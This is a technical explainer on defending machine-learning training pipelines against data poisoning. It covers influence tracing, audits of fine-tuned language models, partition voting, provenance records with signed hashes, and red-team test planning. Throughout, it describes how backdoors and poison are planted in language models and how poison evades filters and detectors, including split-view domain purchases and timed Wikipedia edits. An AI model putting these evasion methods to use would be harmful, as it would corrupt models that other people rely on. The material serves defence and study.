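The same example can have a high score in one training run and a low score in the next, for instance because the model saw it earlier in training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *f-INE* that averaging across runs can hide important differences between examples. Removing one example might raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every time, while removing another raises it by one percentage point in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a defender who retrains once will probably see no benefit from removing the second example.

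f-INE therefore compares two whole distributions. It repeatedly measures how well the gradients of a random batch match the failure, with and without the suspect example in the batch. The easier it is to tell the two sets of measurements apart, the higher the example's influence.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They added 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions and responses, and used ten test questions about him to represent the failure. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that uses averages. An investigator would read about 210 examples to find 30 or so poisoned ones, and would miss up to 20. This is much better than reading examples at random, but not good enough for automatic removal.

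*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a much better result for a method that traces bad outputs back to training examples using gradients of the model's internal representations. When 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned with a backdoor, the method identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision, while ordinary gradient methods did poorly. But all the poisoned examples shared one trigger word, so they were probably easier to find than varied opinions about a politician would be.

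#### From examples to users

Two older tools for classifiers also start from a misclassified input. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes both. Poison Forensics repeatedly clusters the training examples and prunes the groups until it identifies the examples responsible, while GAS uses rescaled influence estimates. Both tools did worse when some classes had far more examples than others.

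*UTrace* (2024) gives each contributing user a responsibility score. In the email example, this could expose a group of accounts even if no single message has much influence. According to the paper, clean-label poison is harder to trace, and tracing it may require more than one observed failure. The choice of checkpoints also matters, because the defender has to save them before knowing when the model will learn the bad behaviour.

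### Auditing a model before it fails

A backdoor may produce no failure to trace until the attacker uses it. Some poisoning needs no trigger and affects a whole task. For instance, a model might mention a particular place whenever someone asks for a short poem. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for this kind of poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, without access to the training data.

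The audit gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their next-word probabilities differ. Because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model, the three tasks with the largest differences go to a second stage, where both models write several responses to each prompt. The audit raises an alarm if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

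Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned Llama and Qwen models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that the audit raised few false alarms on clean models and was better at detecting stronger attacks. It is therefore most likely to miss weak attacks, since a phrase that appears in 30% of responses would not reach the threshold.

The list of tasks must also include the poisoned one. A backdoor with a secret trigger phrase, like the one that needed only 250 documents, would probably not appear in the responses. When the audit raises an alarm, it identifies a task and a phrase, but the defender still has to find the training examples responsible.

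### Limiting the damage by voting

Partition-based methods limit how much poisoned examples can change an answer, without trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. It classifies an input by taking the most common answer among the k models.

A hash function turns each example's content into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k decides which part the example goes into. Because this depends only on the example itself, adding poison cannot move any other example to a different part. The training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers used in training.

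An added example therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 that a message is legitimate. Each changed vote moves from the winning side to the other, so the gap shrinks by two. After 199 changes, the vote is still 501 to 499, so 199 added examples can't reverse the answer, whatever they contain, though 200 could tie the vote.

In general, the number of added or removed examples that an answer is certain to withstand is

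(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2,

rounded down, after first subtracting 1 from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may put the new one in another. The 700 to 300 vote therefore withstands only 99 alterations.

The guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool the models without poison, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). If the clean models would classify a message with the trigger correctly by 700 votes to 300, 199 poisoned messages cannot change the outcome.

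#### The price of a guarantee

With 1,000 models, each learns from only a thousandth of the data. This table shows how accuracy falls as the data is split into more parts. The last column gives the number of training images that can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
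| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 45% | None |

A model can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, but it needs more for the photos in CIFAR-10. An ordinary model classifies about 95% of those photos correctly. Even the version with 50 parts makes about six times as many mistakes, in return for a guarantee against nine poisoned images.

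The trade-off is much better if attackers can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images without labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the classifications of at least half of the images withstood 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. For example, if that method needs 1,000 images, a set of 50,000 could withstand roughly 50 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, there may be little room for further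 improvement, because partition voting would already be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as any method can.

Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is probably impractical for large language models. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 500 models, even if they all agreed, and each would train on at most a five-hundredth of the text. Voting is also harder when the models produce paragraphs instead of labels.

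A spam filter is a better candidate. The provider could split the messages by the account that reported them, so that all of one account's reports go to the same model. A vote of 700 to 300 would then withstand 199 malicious accounts, however many messages each reported.

### What each method needs

None of these methods requires a set of verified clean training examples, but each requires something else.

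| Method | What the defender must have | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Class labels | A model to inspect, a final model, and one for each suspect group under the most reliable check |
| Spectral signatures | Class labels and an upper limit on the poison in a class | A model to inspect and a final model |
| EPIC | Class labels and control of the training run | None |
| GradSentry | The fine-tuning data and a gradient for each example | None after fine-tuning, unless the defender removes examples and retrains |
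| Influence and tracing | An observed failure, the training data and usually saved checkpoints | None to rank the examples, but one run to remove them |
| Localize-and-Detect | The base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one | None |
| Partition voting | A task with a fixed set of answers | One model for each part |

Clean data can still help set thresholds. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to measure the normal silhouette score for an unpoisoned class, because the scores of clean and poisoned classes overlap.

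## Recording and verifying where training data came from

Data provenance is a record of where data came from, who handled it and what changes they made. A defender who has found a few bad examples needs this record to find out who supplied them and what else came from the same source. The defender can also use it before suspecting an attack, to check that the data entering a training run is the data that someone approved.

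### What to record

A usable record lets an investigator trace an example to its source and find everything else that source supplied. For the spam filter, each message's record might have these fields.

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The account that reported the message, and the date it opened | Find everything else from that account |
| Collection time | 3 March, 14:07 | Match a shift to a burst of reports or a software release |
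| Content hash | A short code computed from the message | Detect later changes |
| Licence | The terms on which the provider may use the message | Follow repackaged data back to the original publisher |
| Transformations | Version 2.3 of the cleaning program removed an attachment | Repeat the step or reverse a faulty one |
| Labeller | The user or employee who chose "not spam" | Recheck one person's work |
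| Approver | The employee who released the batch | Find out which checks the batch passed |

Records of where documents came from take up little space compared with the documents themselves. At 500 bytes each, records for 260 million web documents would need 130 gigabytes, about an eighth of the size of the text if the documents average 1,000 tokens. Collecting the information is harder than storing it, especially if nobody wrote it down when the documents were gathered.

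### How hashes, signatures and logs reveal changes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit hashes, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A defender can therefore check whether a file has changed by saving its hash at collection and comparing it with the hash computed before training.

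That comparison fails if an attacker can replace both the message and its saved hash. A digital signature solves this problem. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes a way to authenticate machine-learning files, describes the usual method. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. The recipient computes the hash again and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed file.

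A dishonest or hacked publisher could still use its signing key to replace an old record with a newly signed one. An append-only log makes the replacement detectable. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash can spot the mismatch.

For a large dataset, a Merkle tree combines all the hashes into one. The defender hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single code, the root, remains. In a design for audio data in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), each record's hash is

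SHA-256(sample ID, label, hash of the recording, hash of its extracted features).

The label is part of the hashed input, so changing one label changes the root of the Merkle tree. An auditor can check that a record belongs to the tree without having the whole dataset, using about log₂ N hashes for N records, or about 30 for a billion.

### One message from collection to training

Suppose an account reports a message as "not spam" on 3 March. The collection program stores the original message and creates a record with the source, time, label and hash. It then signs the record and adds it to the log.

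A cleaning program then removes an attachment and replaces names with placeholders. The cleaned message has a different hash, so the program adds a second record that contains the new hash, the program's version and the hash of the original. CISA and its partner agencies' 2025 guidance recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry, signed by whoever made the change.

At the end of the week, an employee approves the batch of 10,000 messages. The system builds a Merkle tree from the cleaned messages and their labels, signs the root and adds it to the log. Before training, the training program recomputes the root from the data it is about to use. If the roots differ, it stops. The guidance also calls for a full audit of the database to find out what changed. After training, the system records which root, starting model and version of the training code produced the new filter.

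Training stops if someone with database access changes 300 labels after the approval, but it goes ahead if the same attacker submits 300 false reports on 3 March, because all the hashes and signatures are correct.

### Tracing and removing a bad source

Suppose an investigator discovers that 60 accounts, all opened on the same afternoon, have been sending false reports. She searches the records for those accounts and finds 1,500 messages spread over the last eight weekly batches. She then searches for anything made from those messages, such as cleaned copies, translations or examples that a language model wrote to imitate them.

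The training records show that the last eight filters learned from affected batches, so the provider can return to the filter from nine weeks ago, remove the bad messages from the later batches and retrain. The provider should also check any other model that started from one of the eight filters.

Deduplication can erase part of the record of where data came from. If an honest user and an attacker submit the same message and the pipeline keeps only the honest user's copy, a search for data from the attacker's accounts will miss it. The record for the remaining copy should list both sources.

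Deleting everything from a source can also discard good data. If an attacker took over a ten-year-old account in February, the provider can use the collection times to keep the reports from before the takeover.

The log can keep the hashes of deleted messages, which can then be used to block exact copies. An attacker can avoid this by making each copy slightly different. NIST describes a case in which someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that ransomware. A list of known bad hashes would not have matched the new samples.

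### Limiting how much each source can supply

Records of sources also let the provider enforce a quota for each account. Capping an attacker's share of the training data can limit how far even a slow attack moves some detectors (see the section on slow poisoning).

Because accounts are often cheap, the provider also needs to limit groups of them. If all accounts less than 90 days old can together supply at most 1% of a batch of 10,000 messages, an attacker can get at most 100 messages in through new accounts, no matter how many they open. Genuine new users have to share that 1%, so the filter will adapt to their mail more slowly. An attacker can get around the limit by opening accounts early and waiting, or by buying old ones.

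A percentage limit per source offers little protection against attacks that need only a fixed number of examples. In a collection of 260 million documents, a limit of 0.1% allows 260,000 from each source, about a thousand times the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. For web text, the provider would need to cap the number of documents per website, perhaps at 100. Even that would not stop someone who posts comments on thousands of sites, because the records usually identify the site but not the commenter.

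### How outsiders could have changed web datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker with little money could do so.

Split-view poisoning affects datasets that consist of web addresses and captions instead of images. Publishers use this format because storing billions of images is expensive and redistributing them raises privacy and copyright problems. Each user of the dataset downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. In the meantime, some website owners let their domain names expire. Anyone can then buy those domains and put different images at the old addresses. The name "split-view" refers to the publisher and the later user seeing different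 content.

A 2022 check of ten datasets found expired domains in all of them. The share of images on such domains ranged from 0.29% in a LAION collection released that year to 6.48% in PubFig, a set of celebrity photos from 2010. Even new datasets were vulnerable, because domains can expire while a dataset is being compiled. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

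At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for a year by spending $60 on domains. The attacker could not have changed the captions, which are part of the published list, but could have chosen domains whose captions suited the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. They replaced only images with addresses on domains that together cost $1,000. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter wrongly mark a chosen image as not safe for work more than 90% of the time.

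The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset and counted requests without serving any images. They identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They found no evidence of an earlier attack of this kind. In one dataset, a domain had changed hands and now served different images, but those were advertisements. For LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand of 5.6 million domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

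#### Edits timed to enter a snapshot

The second way affects sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site for training, so developers use the snapshots that it publishes twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot captures the page before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently.

English Wikipedia's snapshot took nearly a day and copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They examined 18 months of past edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They combined these figures and estimated that well-timed edits could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

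The researchers took these figures from edit histories and never edited Wikipedia. They acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious users would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. An attacker interested in only a few articles could succeed with far fewer edits.

#### Which fixes were adopted

Carlini and colleagues asked the publishers of all ten datasets to add a SHA-256 hash of each image to their lists. Six now do, including LAION-400M. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check the hashes. But three datasets that came out after the study's first version had no hashes.

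Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, both came with hashes. Researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. PubFig's script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data. Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, had 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched hashes from an original copy of the dataset. A strict check would therefore reject 62% of the images still available, mostly, it seems, because websites had resized or re-encoded them. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M uses, change little when an image is resized, so they would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

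For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Because editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from an edit made at an arbitrary time, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring it. Alternatively, each snapshot could be held for a day so that corrections from trusted editors can be applied before its release, which the researchers estimated would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the study reports no change to the snapshots.

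#### What a hash check catches

A hash detects changes made after it was computed. Checking hashes therefore stops the expired-domain attack, which changes the data later, but not the timed edit, which is already in the snapshot when the hash is computed.

| Event | Result of checking the original hash |
|---|---|
| An attacker buys an expired domain and replaces an image | The check rejects the new image |
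| A website resizes its own image | The check rejects a harmless image |
| An attacker edits a page just before the snapshot | The poisoned page passes |
| An attacker replaces both the data and an unsigned list of hashes | The poisoned data pass |
| A user submits a false label at collection | The label passes, though the record identifies the user's account |

The original hash also has to come from a clean copy. If a publisher adds hashes to an old dataset by downloading the images again, and an attacker already owns some of the domains, the hashes for those domains will match the attacker's images instead of the originals.

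### Current guidance and standards

The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners builds on this research. It tells publishers to attach hashes and to check periodically whether the linked content has changed, and users to discard anything that fails the check. It recommends a signed, append-only database for provenance, with signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Buyers of datasets and models should consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier knows of no compromised data in them. This makes the supplier accountable but covers only poison that the supplier knows about.

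The agencies concede that ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to compare with. They suggest relying on agreement between sites, for instance by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to plant the pair widely. But the rule would discard accurate material that only one site publishes, such as a local newspaper's photos, and an attacker could defeat it by automating posts to sites that accept outside contributions. If an organisation can't examine crawled data properly, the agencies advise it not to use the data until there are better ways to establish trust.

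NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives similar advice in less detail. It recommends that publishers post hashes and downloaders verify them, and suggests using provenance records to protect a dataset after cleaning. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and lists provenance, access controls and data sanitisation as ways to reduce some of the risk.

Photos, videos and other files can carry content credentials, which are signed metadata about who made the file, which tools they used and what edits they made. The credentials follow a standard from C2PA, an industry coalition. A developer could use them to check that a photo came from a particular news agency. CISA and its partners stress that credentials alone don't show whether the content is true. A missing credential is weak evidence of tampering, since many genuine files have none.

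Companies also need a common format if records are to survive when data change hands. In March 2025 the standards organisation OASIS announced a committee to develop one, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat (OASIS, 2025). In May 2026 the committee released a draft of the format, Data Provenance Metadata 1.0, for public comment. OASIS (2026) says it should work with existing tools and let software process the records automatically. A common format makes missing fields easier to notice, but a supplier can still enter false information.

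### How reliable existing records are

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, has checked the records of thousands of public datasets. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), traced 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. More than 70% of their licences on GitHub and Hugging Face, two popular hosting sites, were listed as unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences the group analysed, 66% were in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and the listed licence was often more permissive. The group reduced the unspecified share to 30% by going back to the original sources.

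The main cause is repackaging. Someone combines several datasets and uploads the result, someone else adds it to a larger collection, and details disappear at each step. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*. They sometimes had to follow a chain of code repositories, websites and papers to find the original terms. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with restrictions set by its sources.

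A defender who relies on the same pages to learn who made a dataset should expect other mistakes too, although a wrong licence is not evidence of poisoning and neither audit looked for tampering. The records are also often too vague for an investigation. Mahari and colleagues used the publication date as the time of collection. This is reasonable for a licence audit, but a publication date can't show whether a page entered the dataset before or after its domain changed hands.

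Records of text written by language models can also be incomplete. The 2024 audit lists 15% of the synthetic text datasets as coming from "ChatGPT, version unspecified". If a developer later learns that one version of a model produced poisoned text, they can't tell from this label whether the dataset is affected. A useful record would name the exact model and include the instructions it received.

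### Where verified records stop helping

Software companies already sign each step that turns source code into a finished program. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes two common systems for this. SLSA defines increasing levels of assurance, and in-toto produces a signed record of each step. The paper argues that these methods are insufficient for AI, partly because training involves randomness and a model can descend from several others.

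An auditor can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it and confirming that the result is identical. But two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so a mismatch proves little. A supplier could therefore publish a clean, signed dataset and train on something else. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is still no efficient way to tie signed training data cryptographically to the resulting model.

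Researchers are trying to close this gap for fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than pretraining. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using mathematical proofs to show that a model's updates came from approved data. It also discusses related work on certifying a dataset's statistical properties without revealing the examples, which could let a buyer compare private data with a trusted reference. But the paper describes verifying training without credible claims about the data as "hollow".

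Data can have a perfect record and still come from a malicious source. The users who sent false reports to Gmail had real accounts, and a signature on their reports would only have confirmed that they sent them. A dishonest labeller can sign false labels, and an employee who approves a batch may not recognise the poison. In the test that Han and colleagues cite, professional annotators missed most of the correctly labelled poison, so an approver's signature is weak evidence that such data are clean. The signature does show whose other approvals to recheck if the batch turns out to be poisoned.

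For much of the web, a developer can record only a page's address, the time of the crawl and a hash of the downloaded content. These records let the developer detect later tampering and remove a whole site, but they don't identify who wrote a comment or edited a page. A developer who accepts only pages with a known author would lose most forums and many personal sites. A less drastic option is to use pages by unknown authors in pretraining but keep them out of the smaller fine-tuning datasets, where people can check the source of each example. A backdoor from pretraining may still survive later training.

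## Testing whether the combined checks work

The email provider could run every check described so far and still not know how much poison gets through. It can't measure this from past data, because poison that passed every check looks like clean mail. The Alan Turing Institute guide lists the difficulty of establishing which examples are poisoned as one of the limits of detection. The provider can instead plant its own poisoned examples and count how many reach the trained filter.

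### Planning the test

A test plan starts with a description of what the attacker can do. For the spam filter, the attacker might control 300 accounts, have six months, know which checks the provider runs, and be unable to change data after collection. Without such limits, the test result means little, because any pipeline fails against an attacker who controls most of its data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which studies poison designed to pass filters, similarly specifies its attacker's knowledge and budget.

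The tester then copies the pipeline and several months of data to an isolated system and plants harmless examples there, such as messages about an invented company with labels meant to teach the filter to accept its mail. The tester lists the planted messages in a separate file that the checks can't read. After the test, the tester deletes the copy and every model trained on it.

Using the provider's own data matters because results on small public datasets often don't carry over. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are both small. When they tested a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photos, only one nearly eliminated the attacks and kept the model accurate.

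The plan should vary the amount, speed and type of poison. Planting 10, 100 or 600 messages, over one week or 24, with false labels, correct labels or a single target, gives 18 attacks. The plan also needs runs with no poison, to measure any harm the checks themselves do, and some easy attacks, because a defence can fail even against those. In one of Abad and colleagues' tests, one of the two oldest backdoor attacks still worked 93.8% of the time against a clustering defence.

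How often a trigger works also depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of more than 200 experiments, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the number "2024" as a trigger in Llama 2 13B. The trigger made the model refuse requests 93% of the time, but it changed the sentiment of the model's answers only 13% of the time.

The test model must also be trained the same way as the real one. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make language models insert a chosen name, year, animal or place into poems. The attack worked 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA, but only 4.7% when training adjusted all the parameters. A developer who tested one method and released a model trained with the other could badly misjudge the risk. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point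 on average, so an ordinary quality test would probably have missed the attack.

For each run, the tester records which check raised an alarm, how many poisoned batches the model had trained on by then, how many planted and clean examples each check removed, and how long people spent reviewing them. The most important entry is how the final model treats the invented company, compared with a model trained without the planted messages. The record could also include fields from *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), such as the share of data poisoned and whether the labels would pass a human check.

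An average success rate can hide the attacks that work most reliably. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran each of 900 attacks on photos of planes eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Photos that models trained on clean data classified inconsistently during training were generally easier to attack. The provider could look for similarly vulnerable messages to use as test targets by training its filter on different random samples of clean mail and choosing messages whose classification changes from one sample to the next.

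A small test can't show that a pipeline is very reliable. If the pipeline catches all of n independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 30 attacks, that is about 10%. Six hundred messages from one attack count as one attack because they tend to pass or fail together.

Pass rates need a fair comparison as well. Zhang and colleagues found that 13% of Poison Fountain's text passed the cleaning steps of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The pass rate was 85% for text already in FineWeb, but that text had passed the same steps before. Only 8.7% of raw web pages passed, largely because most of them aren't in English.

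### Attackers who know the defence

Passing this test shows that the pipeline can stop the attacks in the plan, but real attackers can study the pipeline before designing theirs. Draganov and colleagues checked that their word-count filter and language model judge stopped standard poisoning attacks. Both then failed against Phantom Transfer. Running the standard attacks was still useful because it showed that the filters worked as intended, but it did not show how they would perform against a new attack.

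*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for systems that look up documents before answering, defines an adaptive attacker in the usual way, as one who knows the defence and optimises against it. It describes its own attacker as "adaptive but minimal". Its results show that the defence is weaker than earlier tests suggested, but they don't establish how bad the worst case is.

To simulate such an attacker, the provider can give a separate team the code, the thresholds and a fixed number of attempts. An attempt should count as a success only if the trained filter misbehaves, because poison that passes every check but doesn't change the filter's behaviour does no harm. If an attempt fails, the team can repeat it with the checks switched off to find out whether they stopped the attack or it would have failed anyway. The team can also try attacks that do less damage but are harder to detect.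 *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses a single number to set this balance, from attacks designed only for damage to attacks designed mainly to stay hidden, and reports that existing defences protect poorly against the stealthy ones.

Once the provider has adjusted its checks to stop these attacks, it needs new attacks for the next test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that tested detectors for backdoored models. Teams submitted their detectors to a server and never saw the test models, but the detectors still tended to overfit, learning quirks of the training models or of one round of the competition.

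Published benchmarks mostly use fixed attacks, which aren't adapted to the defence being tested. Although about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an adaptive attacker, the review's own experiments used five existing attacks. Li and colleagues also used existing attacks, and found seven defences largely ineffective even against those. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues refined the poisoned examples to read naturally, not to evade a particular defence, and left testing defences to later work. The TrojAI report lists triggers that adapt to the detector as a topic for future research. Although a defence that fails these benchmarks is probably weak, passing them doesn't rule out failure against an attacker who has studied the defence.

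### Checks that fail together

Adding another check helps only if it catches poison that the others miss. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two filters on poison hidden in training data for popular AI tests. One flagged inputs that a language model predicted poorly, and the other flagged answers that a partly trained model fitted poorly. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, the first filter found only 2.8% of the poison in one dataset.

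Both filters failed because the poison was more predictable than the clean data. On two of the three datasets, the second filter had an AUC of 0.000, so it ranked every poisoned example as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing that ranking would have caught all of this poison, but an attacker who learned of the change could make the next batch slightly less predictable.

Other attacks evade filters that look for unusual examples. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the data that the model fitted worst removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors on instructions, on responses and on both together, and most of these combinations found no poison.

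*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studied malware detectors that learn their labels from antivirus software, much as the spam filter learns from its users. When Microsoft Defender supplied the labels and there was no defence, the poisoning attack succeeded 98% of the time. Several filters and a five-part voting scheme left average success rates between 89% and 93%. The poisoned files were valid programs whose features resembled those of normal files, so running all the filters together would probably have helped little.

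The TrojAI programme measured how much detectors overlap, and the average correlation between their outputs in each round was between 0.68 and 0.87. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors gave the best score in all nine rounds on the main test models, but in only five of nine on a second set of held-back models. They suspect that the combinations overfitted, and that errors shared between detectors made this worse. Combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team.

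A check can catch poisoning that another check misses if the two measure different things. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses two checks to protect models that summarise text. The first filters training examples by their influence, and the second tests how much the trained model's summaries change when someone alters sentences in the input. When the researchers spread the poison across the whole range of influence scores, the share of poisoned examples that the filter found fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The second check still flagged every poisoned model, though the average score of 8.1 was not far above the threshold of 7.5. An attacker who optimised against both checks at once might do better.

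The provider can use its planted examples to measure how much the checks overlap in what they catch. Suppose the first check misses 25 planted examples. If the second catches 90% of all the planted examples but only five of those 25, using both checks catches only five more than using the first alone.

### Finding 250 documents among 10 million

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents in their experiments. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it will find 225 poisoned documents, miss 25 and flag about 100,000 clean ones, so only one flagged document in 445 will be poisoned.

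Reading the flagged documents at one minute each would take one person about 1,670 hours, most of a year's work. After hundreds of clean documents in a row, the reader may also overlook a poisoned one. Deleting everything the filter flags takes much less work and removes only 1% of the collection, though it may remove unusual writing most often. Deletion would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor in those experiments. But an attacker who expects the filter could add 2,500 poisoned documents and get about 250 through.

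Catching every poisoned document would barely reduce the reviewers' work, because the 100,000 false alarms would remain. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would cut them to 10,000, but a stricter threshold usually misses more poison. When Sun and colleagues tested the Localize-and-Detect audit, a threshold strict enough to clear all 30 models in one clean group produced 27 correct reports of the poisoned task. Looser thresholds produced up to 72 correct reports but flagged more clean models.

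Tests often hide this problem by including far more poison than a defender would meet in practice. Half the models in the first four TrojAI rounds were poisoned. With that mix, 99% of the alarms from a detector with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, only 8% of the alarms would be correct.

Adding a second check with the same error rates changes the result a great deal if the two checks make independent mistakes. The developer can act only when both checks flag a document, or when either does.

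| Rule | Poisoned documents caught | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents flagged | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 225 | 25 | 100,000 | 1,670 |
| Both checks flag it | about 203 | about 47 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Either check flags it | about 248 | about 2 | 199,000 | 3,320 |

Requiring both checks to flag a document makes review practical but lets more poisoned documents through. The second check has to examine only the 100,000 or so documents that the first one flagged, so the developer can use a slower method for it.

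The benefit shrinks quickly when the checks make the same mistakes. If both look for odd wording, the second might flag half of the clean documents that the first flagged, so reviewers would get 50,000 clean documents flagged by both checks instead of 1,000. If the second check also misses the same 25 poisoned documents as the first, acting on a flag from either check catches no more poison than using the first alone. Pairing a wording check with a check on where documents came from makes shared mistakes less likely.

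### A pipeline for the weekly spam filter

Suppose the provider retrains its filter on 10,000 reported messages a week. It keeps a copy of the filter from January, trained on mail that its staff checked, and counts how many of each week's reports contradict that copy's classifications. The count is normally about 200, with a standard deviation of 40.

In the sudden attack, someone opens 300 accounts in one afternoon and reports 600 spam messages as "not spam". In the slow attack, someone with old accounts makes two false reports in the first week, four in the second, six in the third and so on. In the targeted attack, someone sends 30 spam messages full of a rival company's product names to old accounts, which correctly mark them as spam. The attacker wants the filter to block the rival's bids.

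| Stage | Rule | Sudden attack | Slow attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source checks | Accept at most 100 messages from new accounts, and raise an alarm if many accounts open at once | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Batch test | Raise an alarm if contradictions are three standard deviations above the average of the previous ten weeks | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Fixed-reference test | Run CUSUM on the contradictions, with January as the reference | Caught | Caught in week 24 | Missed |
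| Example filter | Quarantine the 100 messages that fit their labels worst | Removes at most 100 of the 600 | May remove some each week | Probably missed |
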